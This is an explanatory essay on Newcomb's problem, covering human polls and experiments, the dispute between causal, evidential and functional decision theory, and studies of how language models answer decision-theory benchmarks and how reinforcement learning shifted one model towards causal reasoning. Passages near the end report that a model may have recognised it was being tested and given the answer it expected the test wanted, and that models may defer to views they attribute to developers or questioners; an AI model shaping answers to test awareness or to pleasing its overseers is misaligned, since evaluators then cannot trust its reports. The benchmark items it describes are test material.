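In the control groups, a random device filled the other box, so neither CDT nor EDT gives any reason to turn down a dollar. Yet 15% to 26% of people turned it down, even after passing a comprehension check. Some of the one-boxers in every earlier poll probably did the same, out of confusion or a liking for gambles. Subtracting the control groups' rates leaves 15 to 30 percentage points of one-boxing that the supposed prediction accounts for.

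Naito and Shirado interpret this increase as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but the participants' own estimates don't fit that interpretation very well. In the second study, people put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar figures. With prizes this close together, EDT favours one box only when accuracy is above two-thirds. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so a one-boxer with the average belief went against both EDT and CDT. One-boxing could still make sense under EDT for the participants who gave higher estimates.

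In exploratory analyses, one-boxers scored higher than two-boxers on a measure of AI literacy and were more willing to take risks, while beliefs about free will were unrelated to the choice. These results don't suggest that one-boxing came from ignorance of the technology. When participants explained their choices, one-boxers tended to mention the prediction, and two-boxers tended to treat their choice as independent of it. Participants rarely said that they simply preferred one option.

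The story also affected people's choices in a third study, which replaced the boxes with everyday situations that had a similar structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and it made the offer only if it predicted that you would not interview anywhere else. You then decide whether to turn down another interview. Across the situations, 27% of people chose the equivalent of one box when an AI had made the prediction and 37% when a human expert had, compared with 11% when there was no prediction.

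### The effect of a slight suspicion

The philosopher Dilip Ninan, whose argument Greene and colleagues discuss, thinks that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should allow at least a small chance that their choice does affect what is in the box. Even a very small chance can change what CDT recommends. Let c be your credence that your choice settles the contents, so that one-boxing would guarantee the large prize and two-boxing would rule it out. Otherwise, your choice has no effect. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is then:

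c × large prize − small prize

One-boxing is therefore better whenever c exceeds the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, a suspicion with a probability just over one in a thousand is enough. The table compares this threshold with the accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

| Experiment | Prizes | Suspicion needed under CDT | Accuracy needed under EDT | Share taking one box |
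|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 20 and 250 points | 8% | 54% | 65% |
| Greene and colleagues, first | $1,000 and $1 million | 0.1% | 50.05% | 85% |
| Greene and colleagues, second | $1,000 and $1 million | 0.1% | 50.05% | 34% |
| Naito and Shirado, AI as predictor | $1 and $3 | 33% | 67% | 41–45% |

The prizes alone can't explain these results, since Greene and colleagues used the same ones in both experiments. But no story is likely to bring an untrained reader's suspicion that they have some influence below one in a thousand, especially when it describes a machine that has never been wrong. Many people who refuse the $1,000 could be reasoning causally about a situation they think they might influence.

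Neither side can therefore get much support from the public. Evidentialists who cite the early majorities for one box need to show that those people were not relying on some imagined influence, while the 66% in the later experiment help causal theorists only if they can show that these people believed in the machine's accuracy and took the money anyway. Because the early respondents may have imagined such an influence, the early polls also don't show that most people choose wrongly if CDT is correct, as Greene and colleagues point out.

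The results also leave it unclear which answer beginners start with, which makes the skill view harder to assess. If beginners mostly take one box, the two-box majority among specialists could be the result of learning. But if beginners who have considered all four outcomes mostly take both, specialists may only be keeping the answer they would have given on their first careful reading. The experiments lend some support to the idea that the problem is ill-posed, because adding a few details changed the majority answer. But people still disagreed after the details were added, and a third of those who answered all four questions correctly refused the $1,000.

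To find out which theory an untrained person favours, experimenters would also have to ask, at least, whether the person thinks their choice could affect the money and how likely they think the million is after each choice. CDT and EDT conflict only for people who think their choice can't affect the money but that taking only one box makes the million more likely. None of the papers on these experiments reports how that group chose.

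## Why many AI-safety researchers reject causal decision theory

Most people in the polls and experiments had never thought about Newcomb's problem before, but researchers and writers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, and the forum LessWrong have argued about it for years. They mostly favour taking one box, and some of them have developed a new decision theory that recommends it. Part of their dispute with academic philosophers disappears if we distinguish which act is rational from which kind of agent to build, but the rest is a real disagreement about rational action.

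### How well documented the rejection is

*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* quotes the clearest figures, which come from LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers. Of 1,183 respondents, 726 (61.4%) chose one box and 78 (6.6%) chose both. Another 53 were not sure, 86 did not understand the question and 240 gave no answer. One-boxers made up 90% of those who took a side (95% interval 88% to 92%), compared with 30% of the decision theory specialists who took a side in 2009.

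LessWrong readers were also confident. In a separate poll on the forum, a majority were at least 99% sure of one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% sure. The poll was meant to test whether people were hedging, since even a modest credence that one-boxing is right might justify risking $1,000 for a million. The answers suggest that most were convinced one-boxing is right.

However, the survey sampled LessWrong readers rather than AI-safety researchers, and it is fourteen years old. Respondents were also asked about boxes, not decision theories, so their answers don't distinguish supporters of EDT from supporters of MIRI's own theory. The evidence that many AI-safety researchers reject CDT includes no representative survey of the field and consists mainly of their publications and what members of the community say about one another.

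In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that both CDT and EDT are inadequate and propose functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky is MIRI's best-known writer, and Nate Soares was then its executive director. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) describes FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the case against CDT in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Philosophy*. The paper's 2017 abstract said that CDT and EDT both face "fatal counterexamples", but the published version dropped the word "fatal".

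Other evidence is more anecdotal. In Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between researchers at MIRI and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Abram Demski reports near-agreement on FDT's central idea among people who have thought about it a lot. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critic's post, jokes that its author spent half of a stay in the San Francisco Bay Area arguing with people about decision theory. These are impressions from people in the same circles, and the critic is one of several people in or near the community who disagree with FDT.

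### How functional decision theory works

FDT starts from the idea that the same decision procedure can be at work in more than one place. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises the theory as choosing the output of your decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT reasons like this:

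1. My way of deciding is a function, a fixed rule that turns my beliefs and goals into a choice.
2. The predictor has an accurate model of that function, and filled the boxes according to what the model did.
3. If the function's output is "one box", the model's output was almost certainly "one box" too, so the million is there. If the output is "both boxes", the opaque box is almost certainly empty.
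4. The first possibility is better, so I take one box.

With the 99% accurate predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use, FDT and EDT both value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. But FDT counts a correlation between an act and an outcome only when both depend on the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so.

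FDT and EDT give different answers to the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding cancer is worth $1 million. EDT, in its standard form, recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking, because the lesion contains no model of your reasoning and your chance of cancer is the same whether or not you smoke.

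FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when the two boxes are transparent. Suppose you can see $1,000 in one box and $1 million in the other, and you know that the predictor put the million there only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already there. EDT does too, as it does whenever you already know what the boxes contain. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if your decision function's output were "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the other box empty.

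Under FDT, you therefore judge a choice by how well the whole rule does, even after you have seen which outcome you got. Always taking one box is worth as much when the box is transparent as when it is opaque, but if the predictor is 99% accurate, you will find the box empty one time in a hundred. Supporters who apply FDT consistently say you should still take the empty box and leave the $1,000.

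Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes this kind of reasoning look more sensible. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her when you arrive. Once you are in town, you have nothing to gain by paying if you are selfish. CDT and EDT therefore recommend keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying. A driver who foresees that you will keep the money will leave you in the desert.

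### Objections and replies

The best-known objection to functional decision theory is Bomb, a case from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb inside that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right-hand box. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

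CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box with the bomb in it, because if the agent's decision function output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have left that box safe. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the better option when you know exactly what each one will give you.

Defenders of FDT reply that Bomb describes only the one unlucky case. People who would go left save $100 in nearly every case and die in one out of 10²⁴, assuming the predictor's errors are equally likely in both directions. Going left is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than about $10²⁶, which is $100 divided by the error rate. Demski compares the objection to a gambler complaining about losing an excellent bet. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike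 Problems* traces FDT's answers to the dependence between chooser and predictor, and argues that this dependence also makes one-boxing right in Newcomb's problem.

This reply explains why someone would want to be the kind of person who goes left. MacAskill can accept that and still say that someone looking at a bomb faces a different question. Unlike the gambler, who has already lost, the person in Bomb can still walk away. The analogy works only if one already thinks a choice should be judged as part of a policy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

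A less dramatic objection may matter more for Newcomb's problem. A predictor might be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning, for example by using statistics about age or nationality. Such a predictor resembles the lesion, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill argues that FDT therefore does not recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem, although one-boxing was a large part of FDT's appeal. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. If there isn't, it may be unclear whether you and the predictor depend on the same function.

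The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his criticisms. His *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a blackmailer who threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. You will never face anything similar again, so refusing cannot build a reputation. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who expected you to refuse would probably have left you alone. Schwarz finds this insane, since you can no longer avoid the blackmail, but he admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

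One LessWrong user replied that you may not know whether you are the real victim. If you refuse, the user argued, you are probably a hypothetical version of yourself whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering, and your refusal prevents the threat. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical. He could see the idea behind the reply but found no argument for why it should affect what is rational.

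Schwarz offers his own counterexample, Procreation, to the claim that people who follow FDT do better. In it, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather live miserably than not exist. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. People who follow CDT have no such reason to have children and live happier lives. A commenter objected that the story is impossible because your father would have needed the same reason, as would his father, and so on without end. Schwarz replied that he meant a case in which your father's choice makes yours likely but not certain, which involves no contradiction.

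Schwarz's most technical objection is that FDT requires people to reason from mathematical falsehoods. If your function's output is in fact "both boxes", then to evaluate one-boxing you must imagine that the same function, given the same input, has a different output. This is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. In standard logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to assign probabilities under such a supposition, and Schwarz notes that they treat this as the main open question for their theory.

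The problem also affects the formal support for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to borrow Joyce's representation theorem, which covers both CDT and EDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to remain coherent when she supposes that she performs an act, and supposing a mathematical falsehood probably makes them incoherent. He suggests that people could instead suppose that they are the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. That change might rescue something close to FDT, but he would still not accept its answers.

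### Judging an act and designing an agent

In November 2019, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum debated decision theory at length under a post inviting questions, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher with some sympathy for CDT, suggested that philosophers usually use "decision theory" to mean a criterion of rightness (a claim about what makes a decision rational), while people in AI safety often seem to mean a decision procedure (a method that an agent follows when it chooses).

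In ethics, too, the criterion for a right act can differ from the best method of deciding what to do. A utilitarian may think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and still advise people not to calculate happiness before every act, because people who do so often calculate badly or lose the trust of others. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing if, by that criterion, people should use some other method to decide.

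CDT is self-effacing in Newcomb's problem, because it can recommend that an agent make herself violate it. Suppose that a causal theorist hears about the boxes a day before the predictor studies her, and that someone offers her a drug that will make her take one box. Taking the drug would influence the prediction, making the predictor very likely to put the million in the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, CDT recommends taking the drug at any price up to $979,000, the difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers can expect to win.

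The same calculation applies to an engineer who has to program a robot before the predictor examines it. If he accepts CDT, he should program it to take one box. When the robot later leaves the $1,000 behind, he can consistently think that it is acting irrationally and be glad that he built it that way. If he were choosing himself after the prediction was made, he would take both boxes.

| Theory | Before the prediction: which kind of agent to build or become | After the prediction: which act is rational |
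|---|---|---|
| CDT | One that takes one box | Take both boxes |
| EDT | One that takes one box | Take one box |
| FDT | One that takes one box | Take one box |

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the same fact. They point out that a causal theorist would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box but would turn down a commitment not to smoke in the lesion problem. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice, and that a theory recommending one-boxing without any need for commitments would be better.

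The distinction could explain some of the gap between the surveys. One commenter on the LessWrong post about the 2012 results guessed that most people read Newcomb's problem as a question about what is logical in the abstract, while LessWrong readers read it as a question about what they should do to win. If so, some of the 726 one-boxers were saying what kind of person they would want to be, and many two-boxing philosophers would agree with them. Researchers could test this by asking each person which act is rational once the boxes are full and which kind of agent they would build beforehand.

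### What remains of the disagreement

Garfinkel's main opponent in the discussion, who defended MIRI's approach, denied that the institute was only asking about procedures. He said MIRI was more interested in general truths about good reasoning than in specifying an algorithm, and that it aimed to understand how decision-making works, not to select a theory to install in future AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares also present FDT as a "normative principle for action", and they recommend one-boxing even to people who made no commitment in advance, whereas causal theorists recommend that such people two-box.

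The discussion under Shlegeris's post traced the remaining disagreement to two principles:

- Don't Make Things Worse: a decision is irrational if it would definitely make things worse.
- No Self-Effacement: if it is rational to commit to a procedure, the choices that the procedure produces are rational too.

The transparent boxes show why nobody can accept both No Self-Effacement and Don't Make Things Worse. Everyone agrees that, before the prediction, it is rational to commit to taking one box. No Self-Effacement implies that it is also rational to leave the $1,000 behind later. But Don't Make Things Worse implies that leaving it is irrational, because a person who can see the money and leaves it is definitely $1,000 poorer than she could have been.

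Garfinkel gives up No Self-Effacement. He thinks that if a pill gave you an excellent chance of a million dollars but made you willing to set off a bomb, it could be rational to take the pill and still irrational to set off the bomb. His opponent finds this position unstable. He argues that if CDT recommends becoming someone who makes things worse, it loses what made it attractive, and one may as well adopt a theory that recommends one-boxing throughout. The opponent also points out that people who take one box end up richer. Garfinkel replies that the argument against CDT depends on No Self-Effacement, and that he can defend his choice between the two principles only by reporting his intuition.

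This looks like what the value view predicts, since each side understands the other and neither changes its mind. But Garfinkel's opponent rejected that interpretation and thought one side must be making an epistemic mistake. As he saw it, causal theorists accuse FDT's supporters of magical thinking, while those supporters think causal theorists imagine themselves outside the physical processes that determine their choices. Garfinkel thought there might be no correct criterion, but that CDT was the more plausible candidate if there was one.

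In an exchange between MIRI and Open Philanthropy staff, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant said that LessWrong's approach begins with "I am an algorithm", while most decision theorists begin with "I am a physical object". If you are a physical object, your choice controls one body in front of two boxes, but if you are an algorithm, it also controls what happens wherever someone runs or models you. This is a claim about what a choice is, so philosophers and AI researchers who dispute it are at least partly disagreeing about the same subject.

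Garrabrant and his colleagues agree much less about what should replace CDT. They treat two questions as open. One is whether to evaluate options by their causal effects or by what they are evidence for. Garrabrant leans towards EDT for an ideal reasoner. The other is whether to be "updateless", which means choosing the policy that looked best before you made any observations, as FDT does with the transparent boxes. Demski considers it reasonable to reject updatelessness as a principle. The community's agreement is therefore mostly about one objection to ordinary CDT and should not count as agreement on a complete alternative.

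The two sides can even disagree about design. If an engineer builds two AI systems with identical programs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and wants both to do well, CDT and FDT agree that the engineer should make them cooperate. But if you are already one of the two systems and can change only yourself, CDT recommends competing, because changing yourself won't change your twin. FDT still recommends cooperating, because your twin will reason as you do. Distinguishing between choosing an act and designing an agent therefore removes the conflict only when the designer's choice causes everything that matters to the outcome.

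*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the concrete recommendations of LessWrong-style decision theory but presents them as a way of cooperating with your past self, separate from decision theory. A causal theorist might find this easier to accept, just as someone can keep a promise without thinking it is in her interest to do so. She would still have to decide whether to cooperate with her past self when doing so means burning to death. A preference for such cooperation also seems more like a value than a discovery about rational choice.

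### Whether the community's agreement is independent

The majority view on LessWrong is the opposite of the majority view among academic specialists, which counts against the skill view unless something misled one of the groups. The LessWrong majority deserves more weight if its members formed their opinions independently.

According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, almost all of LessWrong's posts on decision theory either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Several commenters mentioned Yudkowsky's influence, and one suggested groupthink. Another had found one-boxing obvious before reading Yudkowsky on the subject and suspected that LessWrong attracts people who already think in a similar way. If so, self-selection would explain the forum's one-boxing majority better than persuasion would.

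Shared sources reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of r, their answers carry roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nobody has measured r for either group. If it were 0.1 in both, the 804 LessWrong readers who took a side would provide about as much evidence as 10 independent people, and the 45 specialists who did so in 2020 about as much as 8. LessWrong's larger numbers would then add very little evidence.

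Some members of the community do seem to have changed their minds because they thought about AI. One commenter regarded Newcomb's problem as a trick designed to punish CDT until he began thinking about AIs that could accurately simulate a person. People who work with software are used to programs that exist in many copies and that others can inspect, so they may notice something that philosophers overlook. But the commenter's story fits equally well with the possibility that their work leads them to treat a question about a single choice as one about how to design an agent.

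Not everyone simply followed Yudkowsky. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009, disagreed with how the FDT paper handles impossible suppositions, and Soares recalls that this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Philosophers had also developed related ideas without LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares cite David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn as forerunners, and Schwarz adds Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory. These philosophers' work is better evidence that the approach has merit than the agreement of several hundred more LessWrong readers would be, although most specialists who know this literature still take both boxes.

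## What language models answer, and how training moves them

The surveys of philosophers and LessWrong readers did not test whether the people who best understood the rival theories also favoured one of them. Researchers have tested this on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Models that are better at working out what each theory recommends also tend to favour EDT over CDT, as the skill view would predict if one-boxing were correct. But a short course of training can move a model towards CDT, and rewording the question can reverse its answer.

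### How DTBench separates understanding from preference

The main test is DTBench, from a team at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, and Oesterheld wrote most of them. The score is based on 407 capability questions, which have agreed answers. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect reasoner should score close to 100%, while random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 are attitude questions, which aren't scored because they have no objectively correct answers.

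The XOR blackmail case shows why only one kind can be scored. An agent may be about to suffer a scandal that would cost $150 million. A perfect predictor knows whether the scandal is coming, and sends a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent receives the letter.

A capability question about this case could ask what EDT recommends. If the agent pays, there is certainly no scandal and the loss is $100 million, whereas if the agent refuses, there is certainly a scandal and the loss is $150 million. EDT in its standard form therefore recommends paying, and that answer should be marked correct even if the person answering finds the recommendation absurd.

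The attitude question is whether the agent should pay. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. Someone can do both calculations correctly and still have to decide which one should guide the choice, so no answer key would satisfy both sides.

The best models now make few mistakes on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, answered 98% of them correctly. The attitude questions are less precise, because some answers depend on more than which theory a model prefers. In an example from Cooper, who checked the questions, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered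 "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, although an evidentialist might also think that no warning was necessary.

### More capable models lean away from CDT

In DTBench results first reported in 2024, models with higher capability scores more often gave EDT's answer to the attitude questions. In results reported in 2026, this pattern was strongest among Anthropic's models. The table gives the correlation between a model's preference for EDT over CDT and three other measures. TextArena is a more general measure of capability. The release-date figure for Anthropic covers only its flagship models.

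| Developer | DTBench capability | TextArena | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Across all developers, the correlation between attitude and DTBench capability was about 0.8, and it was still 0.78 without Anthropic's models. Judging by the squared correlations, capability was associated with 64% of the variation in attitude overall, 94% among Anthropic's models and 30% among OpenAI's.

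Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence about the cause than they appear. Release date and capability predict attitude equally well, so anything that changed steadily from one Claude model to the next could be responsible. Successive models from one company also share much of their training, so ten of them don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, finds the same correlation in the company's recent models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), describes a similar graph in the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.7, where the points fall almost on a straight line. Both replications used DTBench's own questions and only Anthropic's models, so they support the measured correlation but do little to explain it.

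Users can set how much a Claude model reasons before it answers, and in the later card Anthropic found that more reasoning raised both the capability score and the agreement with EDT. This comparison is more useful because differences in training can't directly explain a change within a single model. However, DTBench reports that its results on how this setting affects the newest models' attitudes were too noisy to say much, partly because more reasoning barely improved scores that were already high.

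The correlation could also arise if every model had the same leaning and the weaker ones were just worse at applying it. Suppose a model applies its leaning on a share k of two-option questions and guesses on the rest. If L is how often the leaning favours EDT, the model agrees with EDT at this rate:

k × L + (1 − k) × ½

With L fixed at 80%, a weak model and a strong one would have equally strong preferences. But the weak model, if it applied its leaning to 20% of the questions, would agree with EDT 56% of the time, while the strong one, applying it to 90%, would agree 77% of the time.

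DTBench tested this by grouping capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude after controlling for how well it had understood that scenario. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, but it may explain part of it, since a few questions are an imperfect measure of how well a model understood a scenario.

### Evidential or functional decision theory

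DTBench records agreement only with EDT and CDT, and FDT usually gives the same answer as EDT on the benchmark's questions. The trend could therefore be towards FDT.

The transcripts Anthropic examined are some evidence for this. When allowed the most reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of them. In 102 transcripts, it worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. With only 12 cases, the 95% interval for that rate is wide (55% to 95%), and no expert checked whether the model had applied FDT correctly.

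XOR blackmail was one of the cases in which Mythos 5 gave FDT's answer, which is to refuse to pay. Under FDT, an agent compares whole policies. An agent who would pay receives the letter only when there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million in that case and $150 million when there is a scandal. An agent who would refuse loses $150 million when there is a scandal and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a scandal is q, being willing to pay therefore costs an extra (1 − q) × $100 million on average, and it never prevents a scandal.

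In its reasoning in the same transcript, Mythos 5 identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and noted that the expected answer was "No". It may have been working out what to do, recalling what the paper recommends, or giving the answer it thought the test required.

Cooper's breakdown of Claude Opus 4.7's answers gives less support to the idea of a hidden preference for FDT. The model did not fully agree with EDT on 17 questions, excluding those like the one about the programmer. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of the 17, so the model was departing from both. Standard EDT and FDT clearly recommend different things on only 2.

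Models choose FDT more consistently when asked directly which decision theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 answers.

### Changing the cue and the stakes

A model that names FDT as the correct theory should take one box. But in PhilBench, another set of tests on philosophical questions, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the standard wording. It took one when the prompt told it to ignore philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. This instruction also had a large effect on the answers of other models, including the most capable.

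Some answers that look like a model's considered view are therefore partly reports of expert opinion. If deference to philosophers pulls models towards two boxes, it can't be what produces the trend away from CDT, and removing it might make the trend steeper. But telling a model to disregard the experts could also suggest that the person asking disagrees with them, and the model may then defer to that person.

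In early 2026, another informal test gave the ordinary problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and all of them took one box. The tester then asked whether their answers would change if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, four models still took one, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer.

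It is tempting to regard the four that did not switch as the principled ones, but EDT itself recommends switching unless the predictor is almost perfect. With the prizes this close, one-boxing has the higher value only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99%:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

DeepSeek did this calculation and changed its answer. Grok got about the same two values and still took one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, that answer goes against CDT, EDT and FDT. Grok seems more to have repeated a familiar answer than to have applied a theory. The test asked each model only once or a few times, and some models' stated confidence varied between attempts, so the results are better evidence that such inconsistency occurs than of how common it is.

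### Training a model towards CDT

Training can change many of a model's answers at once. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 short games with the structure of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The other player was always another copy of Kimi with the same instructions. In one game, two stallholders each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets nothing. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Some of the games raised the 2-point payoff to 10.

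CDT recommends slashing, because slashing earns 1 point more whatever the copy does. EDT recommends holding if the copies are sure to choose alike, because they then get 1 point each by holding and nothing by slashing. Early in training, Kimi went back and forth between these arguments in the stallholder game and decided to hold. By the end of training, it still noted that the other player was a copy but treated this as irrelevant and slashed.

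The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. They generated 16 answers to a game at a time and scored each by how it would do, on average, against the other 15. They then strengthened answers that beat the group's average score and weakened those that fell below it. In a large group where a share p cooperates, the scores with the basic payoffs are:

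- Cooperator: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
- Defector: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Group average: p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

Unless everyone makes the same choice, a defector scores above the group's average by p, the share who cooperate, and a cooperator scores below it by 1 − p. If 90% cooperate, for example, cooperators average 0.8, defectors 1.8 and the whole group 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though the average score falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation disappears.

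The scoring rule has this effect because it compares each answer with the alternatives while holding the other answers fixed, which is also how CDT compares acts. The rule never compares a group that mostly cooperates with one that mostly defects, a comparison that would favour cooperation. Anthropic mentions a more general argument that reinforcement learning could favour CDT, because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that cause high reward.

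The effect spread well beyond the games. When the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, it switched from EDT to CDT on 24 questions and from CDT to EDT on 2. Only 3 of those 24 questions were Prisoner's Dilemmas between copies. Seven involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperation pays only if others join in) and 3 were abstract questions about the theories. The trained model answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the shift away from EDT was not due to an inability to apply it.

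Training did not give Kimi a consistent causal position either. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 answers. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no all 20 times, as it had before training. Mentioning the forum was apparently enough to bring back the argument for cooperation.

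Even a follower of EDT might defect in these games. A model's output is partly random, so two copies can give different answers. With the basic payoffs, EDT favours cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that the copy cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. Suppose you don't know how often you cooperate in such games and consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Your copy's probability of cooperating is then two-thirds if you cooperate and one-third if you defect. That difference of about 33 points is too small, so EDT recommends defecting. Kimi could therefore have learned to defect without giving up EDT, which makes its change of view on abstract questions more striking.

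The researchers designed the games to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their products on anything so close to a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. In more varied group tasks, the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker. The experiment also doesn't count against the arguments for EDT or FDT, since enough reward could presumably train a model to get arithmetic wrong. It shows that a model's attitude can change a lot without any new argument or evidence about which theory is right.

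### Five explanations of the trend

The simplest explanation is that one-boxing is correct and better reasoners see this more often. The trend across companies and the effect of extra reasoning are evidence for it, as is the fact that random error can't explain everything. The main difficulty is that most human specialists take both boxes, though they should be good at capability questions. Training or selection might have misled them, but then something similar might have misled the models.

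Training text could produce the trend even if models have discovered nothing about Newcomb's problem. That text includes many LessWrong posts in favour of one-boxing. A model that learns more from these posts would get better at capability questions and also pick up the writers' preference. Some people suspect that Anthropic uses more such text than its competitors, which would help explain why the correlation is so strong for its models. But models are also trained on the academic case for two-boxing, so this explanation works only if LessWrong's influence grows faster than the philosophers' as models improve.

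The PhilBench result makes it likely that models defer in some way, and deference to the developer could explain the trend. More capable models may be better at predicting which views on decision theory Anthropic's staff would like, or at recognising DTBench and predicting what its authors think. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have affected Mythos 5's answer about XOR blackmail.

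Developers sometimes train their models on the output of other companies' models, so a preference that began with Claude could have spread. This could explain why the correlation is nearly as strong without Anthropic's models, but only if the training affected other companies' stronger models more than their weaker ones. It can't explain how Claude's preference arose.

Some people think training AI agents in groups is the most likely cause. The Kimi experiment is evidence that competitive scoring has the opposite effect, but companies may mostly train agents to work together. If the researchers had scored each pair of copies on its joint total, training would have rewarded cooperation, because a copy that cooperated would have lost 1 point and the other would have gained 2. But CDT also recommends cooperating under that rule, because the act itself raises the total. Such training would make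 models more cooperative without giving them a reason to prefer EDT, though they might still generalise towards it.

Several of these causes may apply at once. Each implies a prediction that researchers could check, but most of the checks require access that only the developers have.

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Capable models trained without writing on Newcomb's problem still come to favour one-boxing | The trend disappears in such models |
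| Training text | Adding texts by causal theorists reverses the trend | The mix of texts makes little difference |
| Deference | Answers follow whatever view the prompt attributes to the developer or the questioner | Answers stay the same whoever is said to hold which view |
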